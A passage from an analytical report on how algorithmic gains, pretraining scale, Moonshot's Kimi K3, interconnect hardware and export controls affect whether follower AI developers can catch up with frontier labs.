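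The estimate of 2 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who didn't test MoE themselves but took a cautious upper limit from earlier comparisons. One of these, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), gave MoE and dense models the same total number of parameters, the same compute and the same data. An MoE model that activated about 20% of its parameters performed better, though it had to train on the data more than once to use up its compute. The main attraction of MoE is that a developer can add parameters without adding compute per token, but this comparison held total parameters equal. The result therefore matters most to a developer that is short of memory, and is of little use for estimating how much compute a developer with plenty of memory can save.

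*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives a range of 7 to 11 for MoE without running any MoE experiments. The upper end is the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours to DeepSeek-V3's. The two models differ in many ways besides MoE, so this ratio isn't really an estimate for MoE.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares several of these estimates and concludes that the gain is probably larger than 2 and grows with compute. That seems right, but the growth is slow. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 25% according to the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted, and by about 15% according to the projection by Krajewski and colleagues. For comparison, the exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer imply that the same increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 2.4.

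A leader with ten times the follower's compute would thus get only 15–25% more out of MoE, which is small compared with the tenfold gap. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding experts can change mainly the constant in the loss curve and leave the exponent unchanged, in which case the gain wouldn't grow with compute. All these figures count only FLOP, but a large MoE model also needs a lot of memory and fast links between chips.

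### Why the evidence on post-training is thin

Nobody has worked out a function like f(C) for reinforcement learning or other post-training methods. The studies by Gundlach's and Josephson's teams measured pretraining loss and left out post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but a single number can't show whether the gain was larger for bigger models.

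There is good reason to suspect that RL's benefit grows with scale, since both DeepSeek and Khatri and colleagues got more out of RL with larger base models. Forethought thinks it "rather likely" that RL and other important post-training techniques depend strongly on scale, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence.

Neither DeepSeek nor Khatri and colleagues measured how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. To measure this, researchers would need to train base models of many sizes, apply both the old and the new post-training to each, and compare the total compute needed for equal performance. This would be expensive, and the result would depend on the data and on every earlier stage of training. Forethought adds that RL may be valuable mainly because it helps models with unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure like loss.

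Some methods may become less useful as compute grows. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", a paper Forethought mentions, reports that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but helps less as compute increases, until a developer with enough compute does best with no filtering at all. If that holds up, published research on filtering would help a follower more than a leader.

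## Larger pretraining runs

A follower has to pay for its own large pretraining run, and the cost grows much faster than the model's size. Doubling the parameters that a model uses for each token usually means it needs about four times the compute to train well.

### Why doubling the model quadruples the compute

DeepMind's Chinchilla study described a model's loss with a formula of this form:

loss = F + a / N^θ + b / D^φ

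N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and F is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. If a developer enlarges a model but keeps the same text, only the term containing N shrinks, so the loss cannot fall below F + b / D^φ. Similarly, if a developer trains a small model on more text without enlarging it, the term containing N stays fixed and limits how far the loss can fall.

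Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, and the developer has to choose the split. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. Calling that number k:

compute ≈ 6 × N × kN = 6kN²

At 100 tokens per parameter, training a 50-billion-parameter model takes 5 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A 100-billion-parameter model takes 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A trillion-parameter model takes 100 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek used for V4, and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At DeepSeek's cost per operation for V3, the 100-billion-parameter run would cost about $10 million and the trillion-parameter run about $1 billion. Newer chips would lower both costs, but the hundredfold difference would remain.

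For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, N means the active parameters, so adding experts takes memory but little extra training compute.

Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Moonshot pretrained *Kimi K2*, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 484 tokens per active parameter. A follower that trains this way gets a somewhat weaker model than the same training compute could produce, but uses less compute on every answer the model later generates.

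### What the extra size adds

The best-documented benefit of a larger model is better recall of obscure facts. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. One easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one is when a particular Taiwanese university was founded. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found serious mistakes in it, but they still concluded that scores closely track parameter count among open models. Size explained 78–92% of the variation in scores, depending on the scoring method.

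Better training hasn't substituted for size on this test of rare facts. Models from April 2026 recalled them no better than 2023 models with the same number of parameters, and this result held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence tried. Over the same period, models of a given size improved a great deal on tests of general knowledge and programming.

For MoE models, however, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores, compared with 51% for active parameters. So a follower can add a good deal of factual memory by adding experts, without the fourfold increase in compute. The follower can also let the model search the web. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 43.5% without tools to 56.0% with them, which is higher than Claude Fable 5's score without tools.

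A larger base model also produces more correct attempts for reinforcement learning to use, as DeepSeek found with R1. It plausibly performs better on tasks it wasn't trained for too, but this has been poorly tested. No leading developer has published an experiment, at the scale of its main models, that gives large and small base models the same post-training and compares them on unfamiliar tasks. People only slightly prefer GPT-5 to its "mini" version, which suggests that the benefit is modest in everyday use. It may be larger on difficult tasks, which make up a small share of what people ask.

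### How much of the lead is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad academic knowledge. They then fitted this equation:

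ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after correcting for guessing, and C is training compute. Models released in the same period share the same δ, models from the same developer share the same ν, and ε is the remainder for each model. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits scores because they can't go above 100%.

The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. The other terms can also be converted into compute. Models released from July 2024 onwards had a δ of 0.692 relative to those released before October 2023, which means that progress shared across the field had made each unit of compute 7.5 times as effective (10^(0.692 / 0.789)).

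The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best late one was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they round to 80–90% for frontier models. They also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. At first this was Google's Flan-UL2, and later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute.

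| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The two columns cover different problems for a follower. It can match last year's abilities with far less compute than the leader used by combining public methods with its own. Matching the best model is harder, because the leader's compute has grown much faster than anyone's methods have improved. The compute behind the top model in these data rose about 5,000-fold.

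The 80–90% figure applies only to the top models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, so the same company can release models of very different efficiency.

### How far to trust the estimate

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used a guess based on LifeArchitect.ai, a site that estimates the sizes of closed models. Their figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it may be too high. Counting all the parameters of an MoE model, rather than only the active ones, would produce an overestimate. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, which it does, scoring 84.6% when the fitted equation predicts about 90%.

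Correcting this probably wouldn't overturn the result. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, still most of the 2.5 total. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the site's estimates, and compute remained the main source of gains at the frontier.

The value of β is a bigger worry. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, it was only 0.47. At that value, compute would contribute about 1.7 to the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, shared progress 0.8, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.7. Compute would still contribute the most, but only slightly more than the other two combined. The value of shared progress would also rise from 7.5-fold to about 50-fold. Errors in the compute figures tend to lower β, so 0.47 may be too low, but the split between compute and methods is clearly less certain than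 "80–90%" suggests.

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D, which omits some of the computation behind a model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as its teacher. The compute counted for Minitron covers only about 105 billion tokens of training and excludes all the compute Nvidia used for the teacher. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore reflects compute already used for the teacher. A follower can get the saving only if it has a suitable teacher.

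The formula also leaves out RL, though the team excluded reasoning models from its main analysis. When the team added ten of them, including o1, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, but compute was still the largest factor. By 2026 every leading model was a reasoning model, so the headline figure describes competition between non-reasoning models, which was already ending in March 2025.

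The 809 models are less varied than their number might suggest, because about 770 entries on the study's main leaderboard derive from only 211 base models, and many are versions fine-tuned by outsiders. The 41-fold spread must partly reflect fine-tuning, which can change a test score greatly while adding almost nothing to estimated compute (6 × N × D). The spread was wider, at 186-fold, on a set of hard mathematics problems, where specialised training helps most. Compute accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance on those problems.

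The study provides the least evidence on the question in its title, at least for the companies people most want to know about. Its developer effects compare each company with small developers. Microsoft's effect is 60-fold and precisely estimated, but it comes largely from small models. OpenAI's is about tenfold, with a 95% range from 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold, which is consistent with OpenAI having very valuable secrets or none. Anthropic's and xAI's effects are almost as uncertain.

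The equation also gives better methods the same value at every scale. If a method such as the Transformer saves more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the regression will attribute some of its benefit to compute. This makes the figure a poor estimate of what methods are worth. It can still be used to estimate what a follower needs, because a follower with little compute couldn't have gotten that part of the benefit.

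### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the most useful recent test of whether a follower can approach the frontier without the leaders' compute. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in K2, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, up from 32 billion. It has 93 layers, up from 61, and routes each token to 16 of its 896 specialised experts, compared with 8 of 384 in K2.

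Moonshot AI reports that K3's design and training recipe improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2. According to Neurohive, this means Moonshot found that K2 needed about 2.5 times as many FLOP to reach the same loss on text held out from training. The figure is therefore a compute-equivalent gain in pretraining loss and doesn't measure usefulness.

Several changes contributed. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. SemiAnalysis attributes a 1.25-fold gain to Moonshot AI's Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of much earlier layers. Moonshot also retuned the learning rate, batch size, model shape and number of tokens per parameter. It found that two common schedules for lowering the learning rate need very different settings, so testing both with the same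 settings would favour whichever schedule they suited. Rivals can now read about all of these changes, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out that Moonshot built several of the parts on DeepSeek's published work.

Moonshot has been much less open about scale. Neither the abstract of its technical report nor Neurohive's long review gives the number of training tokens or the total compute, so K3's pretraining can only be bracketed:

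| Assumption about K3's training text | Tokens | Pretraining compute | Compared with K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 times |
| Same amount as DeepSeek-V4 | 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 times |
| Same tokens per active parameter as K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10.6 times |

Even the highest of these is about a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At DeepSeek's cost per operation for V3, a final run in this range would cost between $16 million and $50 million, excluding experiments and RL.

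Moonshot's K3 was close to the best model that anyone could buy. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of every other model tested.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (coding) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
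| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| APEX-Agents (agent work) | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

On the usual Elo scale, the ratings in the last row mean that K3's work would beat Fable 5's about 37% of the time and Sol's about 39% of the time. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself. Some of Fable 5's results also include tasks that Fable 5 refused and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 completed instead, including 13 of the 80 tasks on one of Moonshot's private coding tests. The true gap between K3 and Fable 5 may therefore be somewhat larger.

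An outside ranking is broadly consistent with this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. But K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, twice the median for other models, so some of its performance evidently comes from thinking for longer. It also generated them at less than half the speed of Fable 5 or Sol.

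K3 is weakest on research-level problems. It scored 23.4% on CritPt, and Moonshot names research-level reasoning as the main thing to improve. The cause could be a base model that is too small or a shortage of good training tasks in science.

### Guesses about the largest closed models

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so it's hard to know whether Moonshot matched the leaders' scale. One commentator estimates from chips and prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has 3 trillion parameters, 650 billion of them active, and that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced alongside Fable 5, has 10 trillion, 1.3 trillion of them active. If these estimates are right, K3 is about as large as Opus in total but activates only a sixth as many parameters, and Mythos activates more than twelve times as many as K3.

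The estimate starts from how many chips Anthropic probably had when it trained each model, and how large a model would fit in the memory of the machines that run it. The commentator then works out what it would cost Anthropic to produce an answer and compares that with the price it charges. For Opus 4.8, processing a million input tokens would cost about $0.57 on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and Anthropic charges $5. With output tokens and typical use included, the gross margin would be 83–84%, which fits industry estimates of over 80%.

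That agreement is weak support, because the price would fit a wide range of sizes. The commentator calculates that an Opus with 400 billion active parameters would have a margin of 87–89%, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the margin well enough to rule that size out. The commentator also guessed that K3 had 65 billion active parameters, shortly before Moonshot revealed that it had 104 billion, even though K3's total size and number of experts were already public. Neither figure is public for Anthropic's models.

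Li's questions about obscure facts give a separate estimate of total size, but the results are even less stable. Li put Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence found that his code had raised negative scores to zero, which helped small models that guess a lot and so exaggerated how much larger the best models had to be. They also found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, and the same method put Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe their own figures either, and present them as evidence of how much the method depends on small choices.

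### Buying scale late

If Moonshot trained K3 on at least as much text as K2, it used at least three times as much pretraining compute, so K3 doesn't show that a follower can do without scale. Multiplying the range of compute increases by the 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives K3 between 8 and 26 times K2's effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 28–44% of that increase and additional compute for the rest. Moonshot scaled up about a year after K2, having decided that better post-training alone wasn't enough.

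K3 was probably trained with less compute than the leading models. If Fable 5 shares its base model with Mythos 5, which costs the same, and the commentator's sizes are right, training such a model well would take roughly 10^27 FLOP, or 30 to 100 times as much as K3. By Mertens and colleagues' main estimate, a gap that large should raise scores by 1.2 to 1.6 in log-odds, enough to lift 80% to about 93–95%. The differences between K3 and Fable 5 are much smaller, about 0.4 on both FrontierSWE and Humanity's Last Exam, and K3 is ahead on some tests.

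Some part of this reasoning must be wrong or incomplete. The estimated sizes may be too high, or the slope from a 2025 knowledge test may not apply to agents. K3's very large number of experts, extensive RL and perhaps Claude's outputs also helped it in ways that pretraining compute doesn't measure. And the tests may miss some of what Fable 5 does better, as Moonshot's own remarks about user experience suggest. But if the sizes are roughly right, K3 came quite close to Fable 5 on most published tests with a few per cent of its pretraining compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute determines nearly all of a model's performance.

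K3 nevertheless undercut its competitors by much less than R1 had. According to Taboga, R1's output tokens cost $2.19 per million when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. K3's cost $15, compared with $30 for Sol and $50 for Fable 5, but K3 writes so many tokens that running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost only 29% less than with Sol. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in the days after investors noticed R1, but less than 5% around K3's release, when rival Chinese developers had the largest losses. Taboga cautions that other news was moving markets in both periods, but thinks investors saw R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips and K3 as another expensive competitor.

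## Custom accelerators and cluster interconnect

Anyone can download K3's weights, but few companies own a machine that can run the model well. Moonshot designed K3 for large groups of chips with very fast links between them. On other hardware, an exact copy of a design like this may not fit in memory, or may leave the chips idle much of the time while data moves between them.

A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. For years the standard domain was a server with eight Nvidia chips. Nvidia now sells racks that join 72. Google, Amazon and Huawei have designed their own AI chips, known as custom accelerators, and join from 144 to several thousand of them in one domain.

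### Fitting the model in memory

Moonshot released K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight Nvidia H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory (8 × 141 gigabytes), which is too little to hold K3's weights. The weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, including the scale factor that K3's number format adds for each group of 32 parameters, and every conversation needs working memory too. The cache sizes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* imply that a conversation of a million tokens needs at least 28 gigabytes.

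vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a popular open-source program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits in a server of eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip with about twice the H200's memory. With the B200, the model needs at least 16 chips. A company with H200s has to split K3 across two servers and put up with slower links between them. A rack of 72 GB200s, by contrast, has 13.8 terabytes in one domain, nearly ten times what the weights need.

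Training takes far more memory, because the chips also hold a gradient for every parameter and the running averages that the optimiser uses. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to the company's training software, puts these at 14 to 18 bytes per parameter for one copy of the model. At 14 bytes, K3 would need 39 terabytes, the memory of about 280 H200s, before storing any intermediate results. Moonshot used a different optimiser, so its figure may be lower.

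### One layer spread over many chips

Developers usually divide a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model by putting different experts on different chips. This is expert parallelism, which *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) traces to Google's GShard system. Each chip also starts with its own share of the tokens, so most tokens are on a different chip from the experts they need. Each layer then takes four steps:

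1. Routing: a small network called the router scores every expert for each token and picks the best few.
2. Dispatch: each chip sends its tokens, in the form of long lists of numbers, to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
3. Computing: every chip runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
4. Combining: the results go back to the chip that each token came from, which adds them up, weighted by the router's scores.

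*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains that during dispatch and combining, any chip may need to send data to any other, in amounts that depend on the router's choices. The next layer needs the combined results, so a slow exchange delays everything after it.

Suppose each chip starts with T tokens, the router picks K experts per token, each token is a list of h numbers, and P chips share the experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each chip sends this many numbers during dispatch:

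T × K × h × (P − 1) / P

With 4,096 tokens per chip, 64 chips, and DeepSeek-V3's values of 8 experts and 7,168 numbers per token, the formula gives 231 million numbers, or 462 megabytes at two bytes each. If the 64 chips sit in eight-chip servers, about seven-eighths of the traffic must leave the server. Sending that share at 50 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for links between servers, takes about 8 milliseconds. Within a 72-chip rack, where each GB200 can send 900 gigabytes per second, the whole transfer should take about half a millisecond.

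Nvidia's measurements are close to these estimates. They compare standard communication software with an optimised version that avoids sending redundant copies of a token.

| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, optimised | GB200, standard | GB200, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 ms | 0.66 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 16 | 5.77 ms | 1.49 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.58 ms |
| 32 | 8.06 ms | 3.06 ms | 0.77 ms | 0.61 ms |
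| 64 | 9.16 ms | 4.63 ms | 0.93 ms | 0.68 ms |

With standard software, the H100's dispatch time more than quadruples from 8 to 16 chips because traffic has to leave the server, while the GB200's dispatch time hardly changes.

DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, and each needs a dispatch and a combine. At 64 chips, the exchanges for one forward pass take a total of about 1.04 seconds on H100s with standard software, 0.52 seconds on H100s with optimised software, and 0.08 seconds on GB200s with optimised software. The backward pass needs the same number of exchanges.

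Nvidia found that communication between experts took about 20% of V3's training time inside a 72-chip rack and 40–60% across H100 servers, before any attempt to hide these delays. If communication takes half the training time, a follower needs twice as many chips to finish on the same date as it would without the delays.

Uneven routing causes more waiting. If one chip receives twice the average number of tokens, the others are idle for about half of the computing step.

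A developer can avoid the slow links by splitting the experts among fewer chips, but then each chip has to hold more of them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s with each layer's experts split among only 16 chips, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025). Each chip therefore held 24 of the 384 experts in every layer, compared with 6 if they had been split among 64 chips.

The same problem affects a company that only wants to run the model. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and ways of dividing the model. On average, communication took 89% of the time. The slowest combination took 3.55 seconds, about 15 times as long as the fastest, which took 0.23. Real software may hide more of the delay than the simulation did, but a difference this large shows that the number of chips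 alone can be a misleading measure of speed.

### The current systems

The makers' specifications give the following figures, with link speeds per chip and counting both directions.

| System | Chips per domain | Memory per chip (total) | Link speed | Who can get it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 server | 8 | 141 GB (1.1 TB) | 0.9 TB/s | General sale; China only with a US licence |
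| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 192 GB (13.8 TB) | 1.8 TB/s | General sale and large clouds; US rules bar sales to China |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 192 GB (1.8 PB) | 1.2 TB/s | Google and mainly its cloud customers |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 144 GB (20.7 TB) | about 2 TB/s | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 128 GB (49 TB) | 0.8 TB/s | Mainly Chinese buyers and Huawei's cloud customers |
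| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 144 GB (1.2 PB) | 2 TB/s | Huawei's customers, as supply allows |

Nvidia scheduled the successor to the GB200 rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, for the second half of 2026. It also joins 72 chips, but each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and links that are twice as fast.

A pod of 9,216 TPUs has 128 times as many chips as a rack of 72 GB200s, but the number of chips per domain can mislead because the wiring differs. In Nvidia's rack, switches connect every chip to every other at full speed. Google wires each TPU directly to a few neighbours, so a message to a distant chip has to pass through others. This works very well for regular traffic between neighbours, but less well when any chip may need to reach any other, as in mixture-of-experts models.

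Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, eight in each of 48 servers, on one fast network. The chips also have a separate, conventional network for traffic outside the system, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as an Nvidia GB200 rack, using five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power. This substitute is expensive but works well for a country with plenty of electricity and no access to Nvidia's best machines.

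Huawei's cloud began selling overseas customers access to clusters of its newer Ascend 950 chip on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These clusters may be much smaller than the largest domain Huawei has announced.

### Hiding the delay

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 whose links Nvidia had slowed to less than half speed to comply with American export rules. V3's technical report put the ratio of computing time to time spent exchanging tokens between servers at about one to one. DeepSeek therefore had the chips work on two batches at once, computing for one while exchanging data for the other.

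Nvidia built a similar schedule into its own software and measured the result on H100s. Even with DeepSeek's optimised communication library, DeepEP, the exchanges took 30–40% of V3's training time. Overlapping cut the part that delayed training to under 5%. On its own, that would make training 36–58% faster. However, DeepEP reserves 20 of each chip's processing units for communication, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient, and overlapping needs extra memory for data in transit.

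With every optimisation in place, V3 trained at 368 trillion operations per second per H100 and 1,048 trillion per GB200. Nvidia rates the two chips at roughly 2,000 and 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so they reached about 19% and 21% of their peak rates. Nearly all of the almost threefold difference in speed therefore came from the GB200 being a faster chip, and good software had removed most of the disadvantage of the H100 system's slower links. This is probably the strongest evidence that a skilled follower can use a published MoE design on poorly connected machines, though it covers only one model, which many engineers have spent two years tuning.

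In theory, a chip runs twice as fast with DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit. When Nvidia trained V3 both ways on GB200s, the 8-bit version was 22% faster, because much of the training time went to other work. Using 8 bits also halved the memory needed for intermediate results, which made room for the overlapping on H100s.

Moonshot AI's *MoonEP*, released alongside K3's weights, deals with uneven routing. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the software copies that expert onto a less busy chip for one step and divides the tokens between the copies, so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. Moonshot tested it on eight H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. As routing became more uneven, training with DeepEP slowed down and eventually ran out of memory, while training with MoonEP stayed at the same speed.

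MoonEP saves more time the more uneven the routing is, and little if routing is already even. If the busiest chip has 50% more tokens than average, balancing cuts the computing step by up to a third. MoonEP also has to copy whole experts between chips during training, which requires fast links, so a test on eight chips is weak evidence of how it would perform across slowly connected servers.

A developer can reduce the traffic by changing the model. K3 sends each token to twice as many experts as K2 did, but first shrinks the token's list of numbers from 7,168 to 3,584, so the total sent stays the same. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei divides the experts into groups and makes every token use the same number of experts from each group. If each chip or set of chips holds one group, the load stays even without any copying. A follower that designs its own model can make such choices to suit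 its machines, but one that runs or continues training another developer's model has to accept that developer's choices.

### What publication can't supply

Engineers can learn from a paper how to use a chip, but they still need a factory that can make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but American export rules prevent it from doing the same for Huawei. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that large AI chips depend on. Huawei has announced its own version, but producing enough of it is harder than designing it.

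Permission to buy chips matters as much as money. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but not the newer chips in its 72-chip racks. By November 2026, the South China Morning Post was reporting that the US had tightened its curbs (via Techkoll, *China Telecom säger att dess nya öppna AI-modell tränats enbart på Huawei-chip*, 2026). Buyers of Huawei's chips also face some risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules.

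A company that can buy freely doesn't need to design its own chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's chips, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. Custom accelerators therefore give Google and Amazon an exclusive advantage over Chinese developers, but not over rivals that have enough money and are based in a country where they are allowed to buy. Neither Google nor Amazon has to publish or sell anything that would let a Chinese developer build the same machine.

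Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip, are easier to copy than hardware. Moonshot AI's *FlashKDA* is a public kernel for K3's unusual attention layers, but it requires Nvidia Hopper chips or later and only handles reading the prompt. Moonshot has not released its kernels for training and for writing answers, so a follower that wanted to train a model with K3's design efficiently would have to write some of its own.

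Others filled many of the gaps within weeks. The vLLM team wrote a kernel for generating answers. When an independent programmer published a faster version of FlashKDA for H100s, the team tested it on newer chips within a day and added it to their software. *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)*, from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, lets programs written for FlashKDA run on the company's own chips. It accepts the same commands, but Moore Threads had to write the underlying operations itself.

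AI is also reducing the effort this work takes. According to Moonshot AI, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the late stages of development. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), which describes teams of AI agents rewriting the same attention kernel, cites another project whose version ran 2.96 times as fast as FlashKDA on B300s. Nvidia's years of accumulated kernels used to be one of its best defences against competitors, but they are probably worth less now that a model can rewrite a kernel overnight and test whether its output is still correct.

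Experience running a large cluster is harder to automate. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. All the chips in such a run work in step, so one failure can stop the rest. An operator learns which parts fail, how often to save the model, and how to restart quickly. Meta's report covers some of this, but a new kind of chip fails in ways the report doesn't describe.

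### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei trained large models on its own hardware first. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team had trouble with slow communication, memory and uneven routing, so it searched for a model shape that suited the chips. It also separated the traffic between servers from the traffic within them. These and other changes raised utilization from 18.9% to 30% of the chips' peak rate, so each chip did about 60% more work in the same time. A rate of 30% is at the bottom of the usual range for large runs, but workable.

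DeepSeek had less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train the successor to R1 on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The reported problems were unstable hardware, slow links between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on chips with slowed links, so it must have had the skill to work around that problem. Nvidia's mature software probably contributed more to V3's training than was apparent from the V3 report.

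The state-owned operator China Telecom has since trained several models on Huawei's chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) explains how the company's engineers overlapped communication with computing, as DeepSeek had. Expert parallelism's share of all communication time fell from 30% to 5%. If the other communication took as long as before, total communication time fell by about a quarter. Nvidia's similar-looking figures represent a larger improvement because they are shares of the whole training time.

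In June 2026 a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's model, according to the Shenzhen government's account in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was a serious test of fitting the model across the chips and passing data between its experts. But post-training can be short, so the run shows little about whether a cluster can run for months. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference and struggling with training.

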